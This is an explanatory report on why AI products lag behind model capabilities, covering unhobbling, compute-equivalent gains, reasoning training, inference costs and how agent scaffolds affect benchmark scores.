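# Hobbled AI systems: why products and economic effects lag behind what AI models can do

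## What does it mean to say that an AI system is hobbled?

An AI system is hobbled when a removable limit keeps it from using an ability it already has. The limit may lie in the later stages of its training, the software around it, or the product's settings. Unhobbling means removing such a limit without training a larger underlying model. The idea matters for forecasts of AI's economic effects because an ability held back by a removable limit could reach the market within weeks, while developers must first train a model to have an ability that no model has yet.

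The clearest example is from mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives scores for the language model V4-Pro in three modes that differ in how long it works on a problem before answering. On the February 2026 problems from HMMT, a hard math contest for school students, the model got 31.7% right with thinking switched off, 94.0% with thinking set to "High", and 95.2% at "Max".

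The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of more thinking time. Even with thinking off, the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, though within a limit of 8,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 128,000 at "High". DeepSeek had also trained the thinking modes by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and this training may explain part of the difference.

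An older experiment avoids that problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM 540B a set of school word problems and changed only the examples in the prompt. The model solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples showed only answers, and 56.9% when the same examples also showed the working. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when it had to answer at once, but 9 when it could first write out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Wei and colleagues also tried having models print a row of dots before answering, which added computation but no reasoning, and having them explain their reasoning after the answer. Neither helped much, so the gain came from writing out the intermediate results before the answer.

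### The parts of an AI system

Developers train a language model in two stages. The first, pre-training, is a large training run on general data in which the model learns to predict the next token of a text. This produces the base model. The second, post-training, shapes how the model reasons, follows instructions and uses tools.

A finished model only turns text into more text. To use it for work, engineers wrap it in a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that supplies prompts, tools and memory, and runs the loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. A model in a scaffold that takes a series of actions towards a goal is an agent. Scaffolds can be very simple. The one DeepSeek used for its coding tests had a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files and a limit of 500 steps. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions,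 V4-Pro's score rose from 37.7% to 48.2% when a scaffold let it search the web and run Python code.

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of by finding the right prompt, thinking time, tools and scaffold. Researchers often measure a technique's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

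### Aschenbrenner's division of progress

The term "unhobbling" comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He defines it as "fixing obvious ways in which models are hobbled by default", which unlocks latent abilities and gives models tools. Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in the fast progress he predicted, because he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside the essays, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis.

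Aschenbrenner divided AI progress into three sources:

- **Compute.** Companies train models on more and better chips.
- **Algorithmic efficiency.** Better methods produce an equally good base model from less compute.
- **Unhobbling.** Post-training, step-by-step reasoning, tools, scaffolds and longer working memory let a model apply what it learned in pre-training.

He measured growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 10^0.5, or roughly 3.2. Since the two multiply, "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year.

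He gave no such rate for unhobbling, which he called the hardest of the three to quantify, though he judged its gains to be roughly as large as those from compute. A single rate may be hard to find because the gains vary so much between tasks. Thinking time roughly tripled V4-Pro's score on the HMMT problems, but raised it only from 73.6% to 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Wei and colleagues found similar variation: having PaLM write out its steps added 39 points on one set of word problems and less than 2 on another. A larger base model tends to be somewhat better at most tasks, whereas removing a hobble can greatly improve performance on one task and barely change it on another, so the measured gain depends on which tasks are counted.

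### Four levels and three gaps

Several steps separate what a model could do from what anyone gains from it, and people arguing about "unused" AI often confuse one step with another.

| Level | What it means | Gap between it and the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Latent ability | What the model could do in the best possible set-up, whether or not anyone has found it | |
| Best known performance | What it does in the best set-up that anyone has built | Elicitation gap |
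| Product | What a system on sale lets users do | Product gap |
| Value obtained | What people and organisations get out of it | Adoption gap |

Strictly, the elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance with the best possible set-up and its performance with the tester's set-up, so a careless tester has a larger gap than the table shows.

A hypothetical small wholesaler needs its monthly accounts prepared. This means matching each line of the bank statement to an invoice, recording costs the firm has incurred but not yet paid, querying whatever does not fit, and drawing up a statement of profit and loss. In this example, a current model could do all of this in an ideal set-up, but nobody can observe that directly. An engineer can observe how the model does with the best scaffold so far, which gives it the ledger, the bank records and last year's accounts, and lets it work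 for two hours. The model gets everything right except a dozen odd transactions, and these are the elicitation gap, because a better instruction would have sorted them out.

The accounting package that the wholesaler buys contains the same model, but the maker has capped its thinking time to save money and won't let it write to the ledger for fear of being blamed for mistakes. So the package only suggests a category for each transaction, and everything else that the engineer's scaffold could do is part of the product gap. The bookkeeper, who has seen one bad suggestion, checks all of them by hand and still has to wait until the ninth of the month for a sales manager's expense claims, so the accounts come out on the same day as before. This is the adoption gap, which a more capable model would not close by itself.

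In this report, hobbles belong to the elicitation and product gaps, not the adoption gap. The adoption gap is harder to measure than the product gap. A tester can measure the product gap by scoring the product and the best known set-up on the same task, but the adoption gap involves value, which is measured in hours saved or money earned.

Thinking time is one example of how a product gap arises. Every frontier model now reasons before answering, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, and OpenAI sells that reasoning with an effort setting that runs from none to max. The paper reports that raising the setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, but takes about two and a half times as much output. A company that ships the lower setting saves money and leaves those nine points unused. That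 may be a sensible choice, so a product gap doesn't prove bad engineering.

Buyers who never change the setting for how much a model thinks get the maker's default. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that the default was medium effort on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and high effort on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, while Claude Fable 5 offered no way to turn thinking off. On 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics exam, with effort left unspecified, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at about 2 cents a problem and Fable 5 solved all 30 at about 22 cents. Effort alone does not explain the difference, because these are different models, and scores this close to perfect leave little room for extra thinking to help. DeepSeek's own chat app runs a simple one-pass web search when the user leaves thinking off, and has the model search repeatedly when the user turns it on. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the repeated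 search did consistently better and cost only marginally more.

### Blocked or missing?

An AI system is hobbled when its model has an ability but something blocks the model from using it, whereas an ability the model lacks has to be trained. The natural test is to change something around the model without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets), and see whether the model can then do the task.

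By that test, PaLM 540B was hobbled at word problems, but the smaller PaLM 8B was not. When PaLM 8B was shown the same worked examples, its score fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. PaLM 8B had no unused ability for a better prompt to bring out, so the remedy was a bigger or better-trained model.

A setting can almost completely block a model's ability. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared six models with and without a cap on how much they could write. Qwen-3.6-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 92.2% on mathematics problems with no cap and 0.1% with a cap of about 1,000 tokens, although its weights were the same in both cases. The model had learned to reason at length, and the cap cut it off before it reached a conclusion, so the lower score does not measure its skill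 at quick answers.

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between lacking an ability and failing to use it. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), researchers pre-trained models on long multiplication. Some training examples showed the full schoolbook working, and the rest gave only the question and the answer. When just 10% or 25% of the examples showed the working, the pre-trained model got almost nothing right, but after reinforcement learning it got everything right. Judging by its score before reinforcement learning, the model couldn't do long multiplication, but its training data had included the method, and models that saw the working in every example learned to multiply during pre-training. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned both styles of response and gave the shorter, more common one by default until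 reinforcement learning shifted it towards the longer one.

Cases like this show that the boundary is a matter of degree, which is best measured by how much new training a fix requires. A new prompt or a higher thinking limit requires none, so a company can make the change in an afternoon and send it to every customer in the next update. A short round of post-training takes longer but usually costs a fraction of the original training run. If the model shows no trace of an ability, developers need new data and perhaps a new base model to add it, and they may fail.

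Forecasters need to know whether a product is hobbled or its model lacks the ability. If a product does the accounts badly because of hobbles, it could improve abruptly without a new base model, and anyone extrapolating from training budgets would not predict it. If the ability is missing, improvement has to wait for training. There are also only so many hobbles to remove. Once a company has let a model think before answering, the model's score already includes that gain, though the company may still find better ways for the model to think.

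The claim that an AI system is hobbled means something only if it includes a specific change that would release the missing ability, so that someone can make the change and check whether the ability appears. Otherwise, an optimist can call any failure a hobble and insist that the system has the ability.

### What "overhang" has meant

Writers on AI often call unused ability an "overhang", a word that first referred to computers. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time anyone writes the software. Many more such systems would then follow the first almost immediately. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes new algorithms that suddenly use existing computers far more efficiently.

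In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, applied the word "overhang" to companies' unused capacity to train better models. His post *Are we in an AI overhang?* described an overhang as a period in which people could already build transformative AI but had not realised that they could. GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, had cost an estimated $5 million in computing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so Jones argued that any of them could afford $1 billion for a model a hundred times larger.

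By March 2023 the term had so many meanings that a post entitled *Taboo "compute overhang"* advised people to define it each time or drop it. That month Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang", because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do. The overhang was now unused ability inside a finished model, which is the elicitation gap.

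OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published in January, changed the meaning of "capability overhang" again. It defines the term as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them, which covers both the product gap and the adoption gap. This definition suits a company that sells subscriptions, but the shortfall it describes may still be real. Evidence for one kind of overhang does little to establish another. For example, Google could have afforded a far larger model in 2020, but that doesn't show whether GPT-3's customers were getting full value from the model they had.

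## Which limits have been removed so far, and what was each removal worth?

Since 2020, AI developers have removed the most obvious limits on their models by training them to follow instructions and reason in writing, giving them tools, letting them attempt a problem many times, and increasing the amount of text they can take in at once. It is hard to say which of these changes helped most, because there is no obvious way to compare a technique that adds ten points on a mathematics exam with one that makes people like the answers better.

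In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured each technique's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would be needed to get the same improvement. Their figures are out of date because most of the models they covered are from 2020 to 2023, but researchers still use the unit.

### Improvements measured in training compute

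Suppose a technique improves a model's performance on a test. The model was trained with compute C, and reaching the improved performance without the technique would take a larger amount of training compute, C′. The technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that, on this test, the technique helped as much as training with five times the compute.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights), illustrates the calculation. It started as an open model that had taken about 1.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train. A short round of further training, which added about 0.1% to that total, taught it to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly 20 times as many.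 C′ must therefore be larger than GPT-3's training compute, so the gain is above 20, but the comparison doesn't show how far above.

The same model gained much less on other tests. It answered general questions better than a model with about 7 times its training compute, and it hardly improved at translation even though it could call a translator. Tools may not account for all of its advantage over GPT-3, because the two models came from different families and were trained on different data.

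### The early removals

**Instruction tuning.** A base model continues text, so it may respond to a request for a letter to a landlord with another request, as if continuing a list. To address this, OpenAI first trained InstructGPT (2022) to imitate about 13,000 good responses written by people. People then compared several responses to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict which ones they would prefer. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to make the first model more likely to give responses that the second rated highly.

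Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 in human ratings. They multiplied a gain of 30 from the first step by a gain of 130 from the second, so the result goes far beyond any comparison OpenAI made between two models. The training also aimed specifically at human approval. The gain was above 130 on three language benchmarks, and there was little or none on many others. This is roughly what one would expect if the training changed how the model responded to requests but not what it knew.

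**Step-by-step reasoning.** A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't solve a problem in one go if the problem needs more successive steps than that allows. Writing down intermediate results lets it continue the calculation, because each result becomes input for the next token. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis confirming that written reasoning lets transformers, the networks behind language models, solve problems that they otherwise could not. With worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM 62B overtook the nine-times-larger PaLM 540B on school word problems. The implied gain of about 9 is probably too high, because Google had trained the larger model on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate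 with newer models.

**Tools.** A model uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text, so the model can use it in what it writes next. Search supplies facts that were missing from the training data or have changed since. Running code gives exact answers to arithmetic that the model would otherwise have to work out itself. OpenAI taught GPT-3 to browse for WebGPT by training it on about 6,200 recorded demonstrations of people looking things up, which took around 0.01% of the compute used to train GPT-3 originally.

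**Many answers.** A model that samples its words at random gives different answers on different attempts, so a developer can collect many and choose among them. The simplest method is to take the most common answer. Another is to train a verifier, a model that estimates how likely a solution is to be right. In 2021, OpenAI had a model attempt 7,500 school mathematics problems and trained a copy of it to tell successful attempts from failures. With 100 attempts and a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Later researchers had people mark every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This was worth a further factor of about 8 but took 800,000 human judgements.

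The method depends on recognising a right answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from OpenAI and Anthropic submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned after each one whether it was right, but only 9.3 points when they did not. Even the 9.3 figure overstates the gain, because a question counted as solved if any submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On a medical test, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, a problem that a user without an answer key would always face.

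**Longer context.** The context window is the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. It grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 32,000 in GPT-4 and more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. With a longer window, a programmer can give the model a large part of a codebase instead of one file. Aschenbrenner argued that a small model with 100,000 relevant tokens of context can outperform a much larger one with 4,000. Neither he nor Davidson and colleagues gave an estimate of the compute-equivalent gain.

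### Gains and costs

Davidson and colleagues' estimates for some of these techniques were as follows.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | Above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Web browsing (WebGPT) | Above 13 on long-form questions | About 0.01% | 1 |
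| Looking up similar text in a database | Up to 43 on one dataset, almost nothing on others | Below 3.3% | Below 1.1 |
| Step-by-step prompting | About 9 on some benchmarks, less on others | None | Up to 10 |
| Verifier choosing from 100 answers | Above 26 on school mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Human feedback (InstructGPT) | Above 130 on three benchmarks, little on many | About 0.3% | 1 |

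Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain above 5, and several were above 20. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year. At that rate, a gain of 5 is worth about eleven months of ordinary software progress, and a gain of 20 about twenty months. This comparison overstates the techniques' value, because Epoch AI measured capability across many benchmarks and most of these techniques help on only a few.

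The extra training usually cost under 1% of the original run, so a company that had already paid for a base model could remove a limit cheaply. Running the model afterwards cost anywhere from the same amount to a hundred or more times as much, so some of the largest gains were easy to demonstrate in a paper but expensive to offer to customers.

Any single figure may mislead. Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results rather than running their own experiments, and the inventors of a technique tend to test it where it does well. A high gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on a particular test. Minerva, a Google model that combined carefully cleaned mathematical training data with choosing the most common answer, had a gain of 1,200,000 on one benchmark. Most agents have no meaningful figure, because the model can't attempt the task without a scaffold.

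The gains also cannot simply be multiplied together. Multiplying 20 for tools, 9 for step-by-step prompting and 26 for a verifier gives 4,680, but all three partly fix the same arithmetic mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the gain from a combination falls well short of the product, but they had too little data to measure the shortfall. Testing a combination directly is more informative. *Situational Awareness* reports results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, which ran several versions built on the same GPT-4 base model. The base model completed 5% of METR's tasks, GPT-4 as OpenAI released it completed 20%, and a version with better post-training, tools and scaffold completed nearly 40%.

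### Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

A prompt that asks a model to work step by step relies on habits the model picked up from human text. Reinforcement learning lets a developer find and strengthen the habits that lead to right answers. The developer sets problems whose answers a computer can check, has the model write out many attempts at each, and rewards the attempts that succeed. The model becomes more likely to reason in the ways that earned a reward, which can include planning, checking a result and abandoning an approach that isn't working.

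In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first commercial model of this kind. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download, then used the same method, and Alibaba's Qwen3 let users switch the reasoning on and off, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026). The improvement extended beyond mathematics. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-3.5 scored around the 40th percentile, GPT-4 around the 88th and o1 probably the 98th or 99th, according to the Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* (2024).

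*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, estimated that reasoning training improved models as much as a roughly 10-fold increase in training compute would. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1's score. On PhD-level science questions, o1 performed like a GPT-4o with about 9 times the training compute, although the reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the cost of the original run. Individual estimates ranged from about 1 to 100 times, and Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from.

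About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed no improvement. Reasoning models were hardly better at writing fiction or at guessing where a photograph was taken. They tentatively suggest that developers have a much clearer signal to train on in mathematics, because a computer can mark a mathematics answer but not a short story. If so, benchmarks also exaggerate how widely reasoning helps, since most consist of questions whose answers are easy to mark.

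Overall progress sped up. Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Some of that difference may reflect where developers put their effort. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up around the time reasoning models appeared in three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allowed five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had done little reinforcement learning for that setting, but the test also had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

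### How much comes from thinking longer?

A reasoning model could perform better because it makes better use of each token or because it writes many more of them. The difference matters to a business because it pays for training once but pays for tokens every time a customer asks a question.

Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. About half of the compute-equivalent gain remained with extended thinking switched off, so they credited half to training and half to longer thinking. But even with thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one, and Ho and Berg credited any benefit from that extra length to training.

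The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted the newer model's score against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through the points to estimate its score with only as many tokens as the older model used. He attributed any gain over the older model at that length to better reasoning, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

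| Test | Total gain | At equal length | From longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 34 points | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 24 points | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 49 points | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's correction seems right for this pair of models, but it covers only one pair and assumes that the older model was the base of the newer one. Reinforcement learning still removed the hobble, because without it the older model could not have made good use of a chain of reasoning 30 times as long. His figures show that most of the benefit reaches the user only if someone pays for the extra tokens, which could be very expensive early on. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from early 2025, reports that running OpenAI's o3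 at full strength on a single visual puzzle cost about $3,000.

In a second paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argued that this dependence on run-time spending would continue. In two charts OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more thinking raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. If reinforcement learning raises scores half as fast, matching the gain from 100 times more thinking takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could afford increases that large only while they were spending very little on reinforcement learning.

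Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the charts have few points, and a better training algorithm can double the slope, at least in smaller experiments. More importantly, the paper estimated that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, though it warned that benchmarks may overstate what small, cheap models can do. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same result with about 5 million tokens, at around a third of the cost.

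Part of that saving comes from training models to be brief. In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded correct answers first and short ones second, which cut response length on mathematics problems by up to 77% while accuracy rose. So some of the long reasoning that Ord counted in 2025 was probably unnecessary. Companies have also stopped spending the same amount on every question. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users had to choose a reasoning model themselves, but GPT-5 switches reasoning on or off automatically (Second Thoughts, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, 2025).

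Rising token use can also mean that models are taking on bigger jobs. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) pointed out that a week-long programming project takes more tokens than a one-hour repair, just as it takes more of a programmer's time. By his argument, rising costs are worrying when they rise relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 did not involve such a rise, but he illustrated the idea with invented data. Ord answered that METR's cost curves for successive OpenAI models cross, so the newer model is not always cheaper for a given job. Greenblatt replied that METR had produced the curves by cutting agents off early, which understates what the agents could do if they knew they had a small budget. Ord accepted the point.

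The most careful measurements so far come from McFadyen and colleagues, who gave three generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the newest from March 2026, the same scaffold and token budgets. Later models solved more tasks on all five main benchmarks and on a set of hacking exercises. On four of these six task sets, they also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they solved. Longer thinking therefore can't fully explain the progress since the first reasoning models. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the generations also differed in pre-training and much else.

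More thinking also stops helping at some point. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models and found that accuracy rose with the length of reasoning and then levelled off, early on easy problems and later on hard ones. Some problems remained too hard for a model even with longer reasoning, as we would expect if it lacked the ability to solve them.

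### Aschenbrenner's three predictions

In June 2024, *Situational Awareness* named three limits whose removal would turn chatbots into something like remote workers. Models would be able to think for much longer, use a computer as a person does, and learn a job by absorbing a company's documents and conversations.

The prediction about long thinking came true first, when OpenAI released o1 three months after Aschenbrenner made it. He had written that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens of reasoning coherently, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. He asked what would happen if a model could use millions, the equivalent of several months, and guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to make that possible.

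By 2026, raising token limits into the millions was improving results on some tasks. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on FrontierMath from 1 million tokens to 10 million, scores rose by 11.7 points on average, though this figure is rough because they used only 12 problems. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models they tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. These totals include what a model reads as well as what it writes, so they overstate the amount of thinking by Aschenbrenner's measure. Other tasks gained little. Going from 16 million to 30 million tokens on a set of software repairs added 0.3 points, and a far larger increase in tokens on a medical test added about the same.

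He probably overestimated how much training compute longer thinking can replace. From experiments with the board game Hex, he reasoned that 10,000 times more thinking might be equivalent to 1,000 times more training compute. Claude's extended thinking lengthened its output 10 to 20 times, and Ho and Berg's even split of a tenfold gain implies that this was equivalent to only about 3 times more training compute. The Hex result would have implied roughly 7 to 12 times more. Both figures are crude, but they suggest that long thinking replaces training less efficiently in language models than in a board game.

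Computer use arrived soon afterwards. The scaffold sends the model a picture of the screen, the model replies with a place to click or some text to type, and the scaffold carries out the action and sends a new picture. Anthropic offered this to developers in October 2024, and OpenAI began selling it to some subscribers in January 2025. Models can also work through a command line, where everything is text. One of the UK institute's command-line exercises is a simulated attack on a computer network, with 32 milestones. McFadyen and colleagues report that in spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attacks on both of the institute's simulated networks. That shows sustained and skilful use of a computer, but a command line suits a language model unusually well, so the result is weaker evidence for the rest of what Aschenbrenner described, such as joining video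 calls and using whatever software the office has.

The prediction about learning a job has come true only in part. Long context was already impressive in 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro used a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt to learn to work with a language almost absent from the internet. A company can likewise put its manuals in a model's prompt. But the model's weights stay the same, so it loses what it learned between sessions unless the scaffold stores the information and supplies it again. In August 2025 Second Thoughts still listed memory and continuous learning among the functions that AI seemed to lack, while granting that ChatGPT had a form of memory. The usual workaround for long jobs is to replace the earlier part of the record with a summary, as McFadyen and colleagues did whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. This lets the model keep working, but it can no longer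 see any detail that it left out of the summary.

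## How much of an agent's performance comes from the software around the model?

The software around a model, called a scaffold, summarises old records, reports what happened when a command failed and decides when to end the run, among other jobs. Researchers have mostly studied how scaffolds affect coding and other command-line work. On these tasks, switching between two well-made scaffolds usually changes a model's score by a few percentage points, about as much as the score varies between two runs with the same scaffold. A weak scaffold, or one that doesn't suit the model, can halve the score. Scaffolds often differ more in cost than in score.

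### One turn of an agent

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes a program miscount leap years. The agent works in turns, and each turn goes roughly like this:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the programmer's request and the record of the work so far. The model remembers nothing between turns, so it knows only what the scaffold includes.
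2. The model reads the prompt and writes its next action, such as a request to run the program's tests.
3. The scaffold checks the format of the request and runs the command.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the record. Here that is an error message naming the test that failed.
5. If the record has nearly filled the context window, the scaffold summarises the older part.
6. The scaffold starts another turn, unless the model has declared the job finished or the run has reached a limit on turns, time or tokens.

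Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a scaffold that adds little to this except a reminder after each turn of how many tokens are left. Commercial scaffolds add much more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the instructions and tool descriptions that three scaffolds send with every turn. These totaled 16,600 tokens in Anthropic's Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line.

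Some scaffolds also check the model's work, while a plain loop leaves the checking to the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, lists checking as one of a scaffold's six jobs. The others are showing the model its surroundings, managing its context, running the loop, carrying out actions and storing progress.

### How a scaffold loses a task

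A model can make the same mistake in two scaffolds and recover in only one. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to move a text box in an image. In both scaffolds, the model started the image editor GIMP from the command line without telling it to quit, so GIMP waited indefinitely for more input.

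One run used PI, a lean scaffold that sets no time limit on commands by default. The command never returned, so the model never got another turn, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no image. The other run used openJiuwen, which stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout to the model. The model worked out that its script lacked an instruction to quit, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed. This success was partly luck, because the command had saved the image before it hung. Still, the model in PI had no chance to try to recover.

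A scaffold can also end a run too early. OpenHands, another open-source scaffold, stops a run when the model keeps repeating an action that fails. Kimi K3 often tried to edit a file but left out the text to insert, and OpenHands ended 48 of its runs for this reason. On one task, the model had finished its design but then made this error four times, and OpenHands ended the run before the model had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

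Agents can also lose marks when the scaffold's instructions contradict the test's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-research test that told agents to leave the answer blank if they could not find the information. The scaffold told them to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful, so some models lost marks for writing an explanation where the test expected a blank. On three benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed, though they might have failed some of those tasks anyway.

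### Evidence for large effects

Kapoor and colleagues built their leaderboard at Princeton University to test the same models in more than one scaffold. For software repair they used SWE-Agent, which was designed for that work, and their own generalist scaffold, which they used unchanged on several kinds of task. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, the leaderboard's page for a set of 50 repairs, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold, and GPT-5 at 46% and 12%. SWE-Agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but it cost more. For Sonnet 4.5, the 50 tasks cost about $506 in SWE-Agent and $128 in the generalist scaffold, before any discount for text the model had already processed.

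In December 2025 the leaderboard's team found that even one of its specialised scaffolds had held a model back. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. Correcting mistakes in the grading then raised the score to 95%. But the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in the team's scaffold than in Claude Code, so the better scaffold depended on the model.

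Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, used the leaderboard's data to compare costs as well as scores. After allowing for cost and for differences between benchmarks, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. They also drew a curve for each scaffold showing the best accuracy available at each price. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as the generalist one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so a factor of 100 equals roughly two years of progress. By comparison, Davidson and colleagues had estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 from one 2023 agent scaffold.

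The factor of 100 is a poor guide to what most users could save. Each curve joins the best results from any model, so the two points compared may come from different models. The baseline was a single generalist scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues note that a different baseline would have given different results. Developers may also have tuned the specialised scaffolds to the benchmarks they were built for.

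The broadest comparison is by Li and colleagues, who tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark in autumn 2026. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three sets of command-line and professional tasks. They also tested OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code with their makers' own models. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, which of the two leading models scored higher depended on the scaffold.

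| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5, tasks passed out of 63 | GPT-6 Astra, tasks passed out of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

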